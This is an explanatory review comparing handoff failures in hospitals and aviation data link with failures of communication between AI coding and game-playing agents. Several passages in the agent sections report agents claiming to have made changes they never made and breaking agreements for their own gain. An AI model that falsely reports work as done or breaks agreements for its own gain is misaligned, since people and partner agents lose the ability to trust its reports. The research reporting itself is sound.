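*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer et al., 2014) provides the best-known evidence for I-PASS. The study introduced it in nine programmes in the United States and Canada that train paediatric residents, who are qualified doctors learning the specialty. None had a standard handoff programme before. Each hospital collected data for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The hospitals did this in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013.

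The five slots were only one of seven parts of the programme the hospitals introduced. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs, practised in a one-hour role-play session, and had a computer module to work through on their own. Senior doctors were trained too, then used a standard form to observe residents' handoffs and gave them feedback. A publicity campaign with a logo and posters was meant to keep everyone interested. The hospitals also built the I-PASS headings into the documents residents used for written handoffs, which at seven of the nine hospitals meant changing the electronic record system.

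To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed the ward's medical records and orders five days a week, along with incident reports, reports from ward nurses and daily surveys of the residents. This method is much stronger than relying only on staff to report their own mistakes. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They initially agreed on 70% of incidents and settled the rest by discussion.

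The study covered 10,740 admissions. These are some of the rates per 100 admissions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (harm due to an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

The figures people usually quote, a 23% reduction in medical errors and a 30% reduction in preventable adverse events, come from the first two rows. Both reductions were statistically significant, but the small changes in non-preventable events and medication errors were not.

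Residents also handed over more of the required information. All nine elements measured in written handoffs became more common, as did all five in spoken ones, including readback. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, so doctors have little reason to reject the format as too slow.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals but rose slightly at two of the other three. Two hospitals began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, far more than the rest, and they account for nearly two thirds of the fall in the total number of errors. Simply pooling the other seven gives a drop from 17.3 to 15.1 errors per 100 admissions, or about 13%. The hospitals with the highest rates may have had the most to gain from better handoffs, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own because they are often partly due to chance.

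Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors before the handoff programme, hardly changed. Errors related to taking the patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero. That drop is suspiciously large for such a programme, and a change in how staff recorded or classified these errors could also have produced it.

### What the study can't separate

Starmer and colleagues say that their design cannot prove that I-PASS caused the improvement. They compared each hospital with its own past, and hospitals change for many reasons, such as new staff, other safety projects and better software. In a randomised trial, some hospitals carry on as before during the same months, so that other changes affect both groups.

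The study gives good reasons to think the programme contributed to the improvement. It compared the same seasons before and after the change, so a winter full of chest infections cannot explain the difference. Because the programme started in three waves, a single event is a less likely explanation. If the patients had become less sick, or the nurses less thorough, non-preventable harm should have fallen too, and it hardly did. However, the research nurses knew which period they were in and could have unintentionally looked a little less hard after the change. The doctors who classified the incidents did not know the period, but they could not correct for errors that a nurse had never passed on.

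Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, it would be a mistake to credit the five headings. Residents in the second period had a new template, at least three hours of training, senior doctors watching them and posters on the wall. The share who said they had received some handoff training rose from 60% to 99%. Any of these measures might have produced most of the improvement. Residents may have been more careful because they were being observed, or the workshop may have taught them to speak up about problems unrelated to handoffs. Perhaps no part would have achieved much without the others. Starmer and colleagues chose a bundle because bundles had worked in other safety projects, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot identify the essential elements.

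Written and spoken handoffs improved at every hospital, including the three where errors did not fall significantly. This counts against giving the template all the credit for reducing errors, since doctors can evidently fill in the headings without a clear benefit to patients. However, the individual hospitals may have been too small to show a real effect.

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in surgical patients in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. They examined 705 electronic handoffs, and eight of the nine elements they assessed were still much better 18 months after the intervention than at the start. That is an achievement, since people often drop a new procedure after training ends. But rates of readmission and of complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly. Many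 of those outcomes depend mainly on the operation and the patient, so better handoffs might have prevented few of them.

A follow-up study published in 2023 covered 32 hospitals and again compared outcomes before and after the I-PASS programme was introduced. Its findings make it less likely that the first result was peculiar to nine enthusiastic paediatric departments, but it still had no control group of hospitals that continued their usual handoffs.

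The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality found ten studies, two of them randomised trials, covering nine implementations of I-PASS or close relatives of it. It concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient outcomes, a higher rating than it gave SBAR. It also looked for research on a dozen other structured handoff tools but found no evidence from more than one site for any of them. Almost all the studies examined handoffs between doctors in teaching hospitals, and most combined the template with training and other measures. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the question of whether experienced physicians will keep using a tool whose benefits have been shown mainly among residents.

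To isolate the effect of the five-heading template, a trial could give every ward the same workshop, observation and feedback, and randomly choose which wards also got the template. Testing the template alone against no change would be just as useful to a hospital that can print a form but can't release its doctors for training. At present, a hospital that copies only the template has little reason to expect the 23% reduction in medical errors.

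### The handoff as a conversation

Some researchers think the templates are based on too narrow an idea of a handoff. Cohen and Hilligoss, and Patterson and Wears, have argued that a handoff is a conversation as well as a delivery of information, and that the person taking over does more than receive information, since a fresh listener sometimes finds mistakes.

This could have happened with Mrs Hall. Suppose nobody had done the scan, and the outgoing doctor had decided at three in the morning that she had a clot and treated her for it ever since. After 15 hours he no longer thinks of it as a guess. His patient summary is "clot in the lung, on heparin", which fully completes that part of the form. An incoming doctor who has never met Mrs Hall might ask what the scan showed. That question could be more useful than everything on the form, but it only comes up if the two of them have time to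 talk and the newcomer feels free to interrupt.

On this view, a template can make an early conclusion look more settled than it is, because a tidy summary leaves out doubts and facts that didn't fit. Neither format, for example, has an obvious place for the daughter's remark that her mother was quiet. Another risk is that people who judge a handoff by whether it covers the list may stop noticing whether anyone thought about the patient. In the simulated telephone calls with SBAR, the information was missing partly because the doctors did not ask for it, and a format that instructs only the speaker does not prompt them to ask.

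Defenders of I-PASS can reply that it gives the listener a part, because the receiver has to speak during the synthesis. There is also some evidence that the programme didn't stop people from questioning a diagnosis. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third in the nine-hospital study, although nobody knows which component was responsible. The critics' point still applies to how researchers measured the synthesis. They scored whether the receiver read the information back with at most a small correction. A doctor who accurately repeated "clot in the lung, on heparin" would have passed, whether or not anyone had done a scan.

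The two sides are closer than they seem. A form that reliably covers the routine items could leave more of those two and a half minutes for discussion, but it could equally use them up, particularly when a tired doctor has 11 patients to get through. The I-PASS studies recorded how long handoffs lasted and which elements they contained. It would also be useful to know how many questions the receivers asked and how often an answer changed the plan.

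How much conversation a handoff needs probably also depends on who is receiving the patient. At a shift change on one ward, the next doctor often knows the patients, and the outgoing doctor will be back in the morning. When a patient moves to another unit or institution, a new team with different methods takes over, and the people who know the patient are no longer nearby.

Leonard and colleagues describe how a Kaiser hospital in Fontana, California, dealt with this when it sent frail elderly patients to nursing facilities. The patients often arrived at night with incomplete information and without essential medicines, when nobody who knew them was available to explain. The hospital and the facility each got a checklist, which a nurse from each went through together by telephone. They had to sort out any gaps or contradictions before five in the afternoon, while the staff who knew the patient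 were still at work. The patient could not leave until the doctor had completed the checklist. Far more patients then arrived with the medicines they needed, though here too the checklist, the telephone call, the deadline and the discharge rule were all introduced at once.

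## How messages between AI agents fail

Agents that exchange text avoid most of the mishearing and short-term forgetting that make readback necessary on the radio. The recipient can reread a message, and repeating it takes a little computing time but doesn't block a frequency that other people need.

Most failures that researchers have recorded happen after the text has arrived intact. But the harness can still lose an important condition when it summarises a long conversation, or leave a message in an inbox that the agent never checks.

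### Two coding agents, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents could message each other at any time, and the harness automatically added each message to the recipient's next input. Software then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent had to add both features.

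| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude in pairs as 25%, about half the solo rate. Their counts imply a slightly smaller drop, 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude. The abstract gives an average drop of 30%, but the number of solved tasks fell by 46% across all five models.

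Removing the messages made almost no difference. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks with or without them, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with them. Messages did help agents avoid merge conflicts, which occur when both agents change the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. The difference disappeared when Khatua and colleagues used extra software to clean up simple conflicts.

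Their explanation is that the agents used messages mainly to settle who would edit which lines, and said too little about what the code should do. In one task, both agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. Agent 1 was adding a setting, meant to be off by default, that controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different. Agent 2 was adding a setting to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. Agent 1 mentioned the correct default, but Agent 2 later reported that the setting was on by default. Neither agent corrected the error, and the task failed.

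In radio terms, Agent 2 gave a wrong readback and Agent 1 missed it. Noise didn't cause either error, because both values were in the text and either agent could have compared them.

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and assigned each to one of three causes:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent clearly describes its work, but the other carries on as if that work did not exist. In one case, an agent even announced that it would use its partner's code, then wrote its own part as though the partner's code would not be there.
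- **Commitment (32%).** An agent does not do what it promised. One agent said that it would add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents fail to exchange the information they need. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

The order of these causes is uncertain because there were only 50 cases. The 42% represents 21 attempts, and a different sample could easily have put commitment first. The separate copies also made some failures more likely, because an agent could not check a claim by looking at its partner's code, as programmers working on separate copies usually can.

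Some habits were associated with fewer conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of attempts, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named more files and line numbers. But nobody assigned agents to plan early, so early planning may partly be a sign that the task was going well.

### Results with newer models

Stronger models have not removed the problem. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of programming requests, and three models with publicly available weights on those pairs and 70 more. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code had to fit together, for example by using the same data format. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions clashed, although it was possible to satisfy both requests.

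| Arrangement (Claude Opus 4.8) | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents that know of each other but cannot send messages | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can send messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents with the most successful messaging setup | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |
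| Second agent starts from the first agent's finished code | 54% | 77% |

There were only 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The most successful messaging setup was also the best of four, which biases its success rate upward. The results for the other models are more reliable because there were more runs. On complementary pairs, these models succeeded 58% of the time when they only knew about each other and 66% when they could exchange messages. On contradictory pairs, the rates were 19% and 24%. So messages helped here, unlike in CooperBench, but they closed only part of the gap and used more computing.

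Mediratta and colleagues also found that the Claude agents never read about a third of their messages. Recipients read only 21 to 23% of messages before making their first edit, and more than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn.

Much of this is simple to fix in software, because the agents here had to fetch their own messages. A harness can instead insert each message into the recipient's next input, as CooperBench's did. But agents in CooperBench still left questions unanswered, so delivering a message doesn't ensure that the recipient uses it.

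The messages had better content than those in CooperBench. In 88% of conversations about contradictory requests, the agents discussed the code they would clash over, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But 61% of the attempts with an agreement ended in a merge conflict. Some pairs agreed on a design and then both edited the same function to carry it out. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner.

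The most common problem was that the agents hadn't decided who would write the disputed code. When each agent also received the other's request, the agents assigned that code to one of them in 85% of the contradictory conversations. Those attempts succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% when neither agent was assigned the code. Some of that difference may come from easier tasks, where it was obvious who should do what. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, which solved the problem but meant the agents no longer worked in parallel.

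Success fell as teams grew in two tests, but by different amounts. In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, it fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning physical tasks, found a smaller average decline, from 49% to 43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable. The tasks are too different to tell how much of the smaller decline is due to better models.

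Newer models also leave things out. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) examined 480 replies that eight models wrote while working on four projects, without instructions on how to write them. It classed 258 as failures, mostly because information was missing. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5, and failures were concentrated in the replies that reported the most work. A more capable model may do more between messages and so have more to explain.

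### Agreements that agents do not keep

Programming tasks make it hard to separate poor communication from poor programming. Yao and colleagues designed a resource game for which software can calculate the best joint result. They ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only scenarios that every model had solved alone when it could see both agents' projects. A model that solved a scenario once might not solve it every time, but lack of ability is a less likely explanation for the pairs' failures.

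The pairs often missed the best result, particularly when their projects competed for the same resources. To see how much talking helped, Yao and colleagues also ran games without messages:

| Agents' goals | Messages allowed | Share of the best joint reward | Rounds with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly conflicting | No | 18% | 8% |
| Strongly conflicting | Yes | 63% | 33% |
| Fully compatible | No | 57% | 40% |
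| Fully compatible | Yes | 87% | 70% |

Talking therefore helped a great deal in this game, though it had no effect on success in CooperBench. One likely reason is that the agents in the game mainly had to agree on a few quantities, while two programmers can agree on a plan and still write incompatible code.

The other comparison tested whether missing information caused the remaining problem. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, both agents saw all of each other's projects before they talked. Their share of the best joint reward rose from 80% to 85%, and they asked for more than the supply in 8% of rounds instead of 12%. But they reached the best result no more often (50% of rounds, compared with 53% before). They also became more likely to repeat a poor allocation from the previous round, apparently because they settled on a plan early and didn't reconsider it.

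Agents also broke agreements in about 14% of rounds whether or not they had full information. Across the whole study, Yao and colleagues found an abandoned agreement in 42% of the rounds in which the pair exceeded the supply. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, its partner accepted, and the agent then worked out a new allocation from scratch. It did not mention the proposal in its private notes, although the text was still in its input. In other cases, the agent switched to a plan that would earn it more.

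The second kind may not be a communication failure. An agent can understand an agreement and break it for gain, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated such breaches from communication failures. A language model also applied the labels, and its agreement with human readers was only moderate. The study used no flagship models and tested full information on just one pairing. Still, it shows that an exact record of an agreement is not enough if nothing makes the agent consult it before acting.

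### Checking and shared references

Researchers had already identified checking as a weak point. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues listed 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which Mediratta and colleagues summarise as system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The paper was an early attempt to describe such failures systematically, but many of its categories concern more than messages because it covers whole systems.

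Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, studied conversation by giving pairs of GPT-4o agents four kinds of puzzle in which each agent had information or tools the other lacked. In one, an agent could see a map but not move, and had to direct a partner that could move but not see the map. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles.

GPT-4o also searched the transcripts for errors and found 1,621. Verification failures, such as declaring a task finished too early or losing track of its state, made up 35%. Grounding failures, in which vague or redundant messages left the agents without a shared understanding, made up 17%. In one verification failure, a tool reported that a grid still differed from the target in one place, but both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool.

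However, verification failures appeared in 89% of successful conversations and only 70% of unsuccessful ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may have checked more often and so had more chances to make such errors and recover from them. Ignoring feedback, for example by resubmitting an answer the puzzle had already rejected, was the clearest sign of trouble, occurring in 79% of unsuccessful conversations and 22% of successful ones. Grounding failures were also more common when pairs failed (63% compared with 42%).

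Hernandez and Wilson then added six instructions to both agents' prompts, including ones to process all feedback, describe things precisely and confirm shared understanding before continuing. The success rate rose to 70.5% in 200 further conversations. Any of the six could have caused the improvement. GPT-4o is also much older than the models in the coding studies, so newer agents may gain less from these instructions.

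### Influence, rank and different models

A junior pilot may hesitate to contradict a captain, as a nurse may with a doctor. AI agents have no career to protect, but they can still defer too easily. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer medical questions separately. They then showed one copy's work to another, which could revise its own answer.

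| What the receiver saw | Wrong answers corrected by a correct peer | Correct answers kept despite a wrong peer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the peer | 7% | 98% |
| The peer's answer | 39% | 80% |
| The peer's answer and full reasoning | 80% | 42% |

In the first row, the receiver simply reconsidered its answer. A full explanation made the receiver much more likely to accept the peer's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. A larger version of the model behaved similarly, but both versions are small, so the figures may not apply to leading models.

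In group discussions, an early mistake can also become hard to correct. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Most of the successful debates contained errors too, but a wrong view of the problem persisted in only 8% of them, compared with 60% of the failures. This difference may be somewhat inflated, because the failed debates were apparently labelled with the knowledge that they had failed. Putting one agent in charge made groups switch back and forth between answers less, but did not significantly reduce failures.

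Accent has no direct equivalent in text, but two models might still use words or conventions differently, as pilots from different countries sometimes do. Even so, mixed teams do not consistently perform worse. In the most competitive resource games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best joint reward, compared with 64% and 68% when each played with a copy of itself. Pitre and colleagues found that same-model teams had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble correcting mistakes, perhaps because they shared blind spots. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, unlike in the resource games, agents in most of its environments coordinated less well with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves.

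Inconsistent names can cause trouble even when agents run the same model. *AgentWorld* (2026), in which agents with roles such as miner and smith make things together, classified 61 faulty messages. The largest group (23) was out of date or redundant, such as a request for materials to make something already finished. Ten confused one agent's role with another's. Nine contained factual errors. In one of these, gold ore was labelled as a gold nugget, but the smith needed the exact item "goldore".

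The table below matches the main faults in human communication with their nearest equivalents between agents. The matches are approximate. The percentages come from tasks that researchers designed to require coordination, so they do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

| Human fault | Nearest counterpart between agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: the listener misses or mishears words | None in transit if software copies the text exactly, but an agent may read a message too late or never | Claude agents never read about a third of messages (Mediratta and colleagues) |
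| Expectation: people hear what they expect | An agent receives a message but acts on its earlier picture of the situation | 42% of 50 failed coding attempts (Khatua and colleagues) |
| Memory: people forget an instruction or an item in it | The text is available, but the agent does not apply it when acting, or the harness has removed it | Abandoned agreements in 42% of rounds that exceeded the supply, some of them perhaps deliberate (Yao and colleagues) |
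| Interruption: someone understands a task but doesn't do it | An agent promises a change and leaves it out, sometimes after reporting it as done | 32% of 50 failed coding attempts (Khatua and colleagues) |
| Accent and local usage | No accent, but agents may use inconsistent names or conventions | A few naming errors (*AgentWorld*), and conflicting results for mixed teams |
| Rank: junior staff don't challenge senior staff | No fear of a superior, but an agent may give way to a detailed wrong argument | A small model kept only 42% of its correct answers (Li and colleagues) |

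## Fixed message types, from controller-pilot data link to AI agents

Text messages can arrive intact and still cause errors. Over the oceans and on many routes over land, controllers now send clearances to a cockpit screen through controller-pilot data link communications (data link). Text avoids problems with noise, accents and blocked transmissions, but crews still overlook words, act too early and mistake one kind of message for another, much as agents in the coding experiments ignored text they had received.

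### How data link works

Controllers and crews build most messages from a fixed list of numbered elements with blanks to fill in. UM20, for example, is an instruction to climb to a given altitude and stay there. "UM" stands for uplink message, from the ground to the aircraft, and "DM" for downlink message, in the other direction. To request a climb, a crew sends DM9 with the altitude it wants.

Each element also has a set of permitted replies. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, part of its rules for controllers, lists them:

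| What the controller sends | What the crew can reply |
|---|---|
| An instruction | WILCO, UNABLE or STANDBY |
| A yes-or-no question | AFFIRM, NEGATIVE or STANDBY |
| Information | ROGER or STANDBY, and on some aircraft UNABLE |
| Free text | ROGER |
| A request for details, such as the assigned altitude | A message containing the details |

These replies mean the same as they do on the radio. WILCO and UNABLE close the exchange, while STANDBY leaves it open. American controllers may not pass an aircraft to a colleague while a clearance that changes its path is still open, unless they have coordinated this with the colleague.

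In ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2010), a reply's reference number is the identification number of the message it answers, so the software can match a WILCO to one particular clearance. However, *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022) describes a 2001 survey of 318 Boeing 747 pilots, 52% of whom had been unsure at least once whether a message from the ground answered their request.

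Time limits help catch missing replies. If an aircraft does not confirm its assigned altitude in time, the controller sees a time-out warning and has to check the altitude by voice.

On data link, WILCO generally replaces the full readback that ICAO requires for clearances given by voice. The crew's screen shows the digits the controller sent, so repeating them would mostly test the software. The crew can also reread the message, and some aircraft can load certain clearances into the flight computer without anyone retyping them. But WILCO contains none of the clearance's content, so the controller can't tell from it whether the crew noticed every part.

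### Climbing too early

A controller often can't give a crew the altitude it wants straight away because another aircraft is in the way. The controller can instead send a conditional clearance, which allows the climb from a certain time or place. Cardosi and Lennertz describe a crew at 36,000 feet that had asked for 38,000. At 17:42 the controller sent a clearance with four elements:

| Element | Text | Meaning |
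|---|---|---|
| UM19 | MAINTAIN FL360 | Stay at 36,000 feet for now |
| UM21 | AT 1755 CLIMB TO FL380 | Start climbing at 17:55 |
| UM26 | CLIMB TO REACH FL380 BY 1802 | Be at 38,000 feet by 18:02 |
| UM129 | REPORT LEVEL FL380 | Send a report on reaching 38,000 feet |

Two minutes later the crew reported that it was level at 38,000 feet. It should not have started climbing for another 11 minutes.

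*The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations* (Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost, 2019) looked for this error in reports from New York's oceanic control centre. Between January 2014 and June 2018, the centre reported 35 altitude deviations caused by pilot error. In 15 of them, the crew climbed early. All 15 crews had received a conditional clearance, and 12 had received "climb at" and "reach by" in the same message. At least 14 of the 15 clearances came by data link.

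According to Lennertz and colleagues, crews see what they expect to see, a problem familiar from the radio. In 2017 New York controllers sent "reach by" 50,695 times and "climb at" only 1,319 times. A "reach by" clearance on its own lets the crew climb at once, so crews get used to climbing as soon as they see one. When "climb at" comes first in the message, they can easily miss the start time. From the 2017 data, Lennertz and colleagues estimate one large deviation for every 600 messages that combine the two elements.

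ICAO's manual recommends putting MAINTAIN first as an extra cue to stay at the present altitude. About 95% of the messages in New York that combined the two elements included it, so most early climbs would involve it even if it helped. Its apparent presence in 11 of the 15 early climbs therefore doesn't show that it is useless.

Speech may have an advantage here, because a controller can stress the words "at 17:55". A spoken readback might help too, since a crew that had missed the start time would probably leave it out. But the start time can also be lost by voice. In one New York case, a radio operator reading a clearance to the crew left out the "climb at" part and passed on only "reach by", and the aircraft climbed four minutes before the controller expected.

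ICAO's manual also recommends that both pilots read each message silently. If one reads it aloud and skips the word "at", the other has no chance to notice. Of the training materials from seven airlines, one specified silent reading, two recommended reading aloud and four specified neither.

The ground software could fix this more reliably by holding the climb clearance until the crew can act on it. Lennertz and colleagues write that this is technically possible but that nobody had explored it because of the expected cost and complexity. Aircraft at the time could not store a conditional altitude clearance and carry it out at the right moment, so crews had to remember the condition.

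### Misread routes

Crews can mistake some route messages for a different type of message. UM79 clears an aircraft to a named point "via route clearance", with the new route given separately, but some crews take it as permission to fly straight to that point. In one case that Cardosi and Lennertz describe, a crew turned directly towards the waypoint AIR and missed APE, the waypoint before it. APE appeared only once, on the bottom line, and had not been part of the original route.

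UM80, "cleared route clearance", can look like approval of the route the airline filed, but like UM79, it gives the crew a new route. The FAA's *InFO 26005* (2026) warned crews about both messages in January 2026, more than two years after AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023) reported an earlier warning about UM79.

That earlier warning, the FAA's *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, followed 20 recorded deviations at Teterboro, an airport near New York. After every UM79 message, crews had to enter their departure procedure into the flight computer by hand. Automatic loading reduces typing errors, but a crew can wrongly assume the computer has loaded the whole clearance.

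Changing the wording can also cause confusion. The American ground system began adding "load new route" to help crews notice route changes. One pilot was used to seeing "revised clearance", and when those words did not appear, he concluded that his route had not changed. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) announced further changes to the wording of partial reroute clearances in February 2026.

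For routes, controllers have a stronger check than WILCO: they can send "confirm assigned route", and the reply contains the route from the aircraft's flight computer. This is a kind of readback, but it repeats the aircraft's settings instead of the controller's words. In 24 events over the North Atlantic in 2020, crews followed the filed flight plan instead of the clearance, or were about to. Controllers prevented a deviation in 19 of them, using either this confirmation or an automatic alert. But OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks* points out that a crew that answers before loading the new route sends the controller the old one.

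In the same 2020 data, seven events are attributed to confusion over data link route messages and seven to wrong voice readbacks that controllers failed to correct. We can't tell from these counts which method is safer without knowing how many messages were sent by each.

### What agent protocols specify

Protocols for AI agents also standardise parts of a message, as did the earlier agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google released in April 2025, organises communication around tasks. Each task has an identifier and a state, such as submitted, working, input required, completed or failed. Each message has an identifier, a role showing which side sent it, and one or more parts containing text, files or structured data.

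These fields let ordinary software match a reply to the right task, or notice that a task has failed or is waiting for an answer. A2A leaves the meaning of the text to the agents, so "Turn this setting off by default" and "tidy this up" are equally valid messages. Structured data can follow a schema, a description of the fields and values that a program should expect, but developers have to agree on one for their own purpose. An agent that promised a change and left it out, as some did in CooperBench, could still report its task's state as "completed".

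Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, propose a protocol with three core message types:

| Type | Required fields | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PLAN | Intent identifier, role, natural-language text | Express a goal |
| ACT | Intent identifier, tool to call, parameters | Use a tool |
| OBSERVE | Intent identifier, status, output | Return a result |

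The intent identifier can link a result to the request behind it, much like a data link reference number. LACP adds a digital signature, which lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Transaction numbers stop a repeated message from triggering the same action twice. But the goal in a PLAN message is still written in ordinary language, so the protocol does little to keep the receiver from misunderstanding it.

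Li, Liu and Yuen measured the overhead of LACP by sending 10,000 requests to servers with and without it. The format increased a 51-byte message to 306 bytes and a 1,964-byte message to 2,560, and added about 0.03 milliseconds. They also showed that an agent built with existing software could use a calculator through LACP. Neither test measured whether LACP reduced misunderstandings between agents.

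### Agents without free messages

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, went further and removed free-form messages from teams of coding agents. In their Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, a leader agent divides a program into modules and assigns them to workers. The workers can communicate only through two kinds of structured record, called artifacts, which the harness delivers and checks.

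Their reason was that teams using ordinary messages wasted a lot of work. Across 104 tasks, these teams spent about 27% of their tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) finding out things that another agent had already learned, and another 22% reworking code because of incompatible decisions. A language model made these estimates, and the researchers confirmed all 50 of the flagged cases they checked by hand.

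A *knowledge artifact* records a finding and the code it applies to. For example, a worker might record that a function called getUserProfile returns nothing for a user who doesn't exist. The worker can attach a short test, which the harness runs before accepting the finding, and the harness rejects the finding if the test disproves it. When another worker opens the relevant code, the harness shows that worker the finding, so the worker doesn't need to connect an old message to its current task.

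A *contract artifact* describes the interface that one module offers to the others, such as the names of its functions, the inputs they take and what they return. The harness uses it as follows:

1. A worker declares the interface of its module. The harness creates a placeholder with the same names and inputs, so other workers can write code that uses the module before it is finished.
2. The other workers register which parts of the interface they depend on.
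3. When the first worker submits its module, the harness compares the code with the contract without running it. If the contract promises an attribute called "errors" and the code has only "_problems", the harness rejects the module and reports the mismatch.
4. If the contract changes, the harness notifies the workers that depend on the changed parts. They can't complete their tasks until they have read the new version and registered again.

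The last step is a binding condition, so an agent can't skip it the way a crew can skip "at 17:55". But it only ensures that the agent reads the new contract, and the agent still has to adapt its own code.

Xue and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three benchmarks in which agents build Python software from a written description. Each team had three workers.

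| Arrangement | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 47% |
| Team with free messages | about 41% |
| Separate workers, with a manager who merges their code | about 48% |
| Team with AECP | 52% |

AECP's headline improvement of 28.2% over free messages is relative, and corresponds to about 11 percentage points. AECP teams also took 16.5% less time than teams with free messages. But the free-message teams did worse than a single agent, so they were a weak baseline. AECP teams did five percentage points better than a single agent and used 46% more tokens.

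The gain was smaller with Claude Opus 4.8. AECP scored 68% to a single agent's 65% on one benchmark, and 70% to 71% on another. In a test with the older Opus 4.6, a single agent did best on the easiest programs. When Xue and colleagues let an Opus 4.8 leader choose the team size, it gave 39 of 104 tasks to a single worker. Average time was 19% lower than when always using three workers, and the score was the same.

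### Format and enforcement

AECP required agents to record findings and agreements in a set form, which the harness then delivered and enforced. The comparison with free messages doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Xue and colleagues added the two kinds of artifact one at a time, but they report only token use for the intermediate version, not its pass rate. They started with the team of separate workers and a manager, using Opus 4.6 on one benchmark. Introducing a shared workspace and knowledge artifacts together cut usage from 12.3 million to 9.2 million tokens, and adding contracts cut it to 8.0 million. Each step added both a format and its harness rules. A more useful comparison would include a team that writes the same artifacts but gets no automatic checks.

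Some indirect evidence suggests that enforcement mattered. In the Opus 4.6 runs, the harness rejected 16% of submitted modules because they did not match their contracts. The workers had stated the interface in the required form and then written code that broke it, so the form alone would not have prevented the mismatch. Ordinary tests might have caught some of these errors later. After running the attached tests, the harness also rejected 14% of attempts to publish a finding.

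Workers used only 36% of the findings they received, according to a language model's review of the records. Findings that had passed a test made up 71% of those delivered but 88% of those used, so workers used roughly 45% of the findings that had passed and 15% of the others. The tests may have made the findings easier to trust, or findings that an agent can test may be more concrete.

### What does not fit the form

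AECP's contract check covers the shape of an interface but not how the code behaves. For example, it compares the names and order of a function's inputs but not their default values. In the CooperBench task where two agents disagreed about whether a setting was on by default, either version could have passed this check. To catch the disagreement, an agent would have to record the default as a finding with a test, or rely on the program's ordinary tests.

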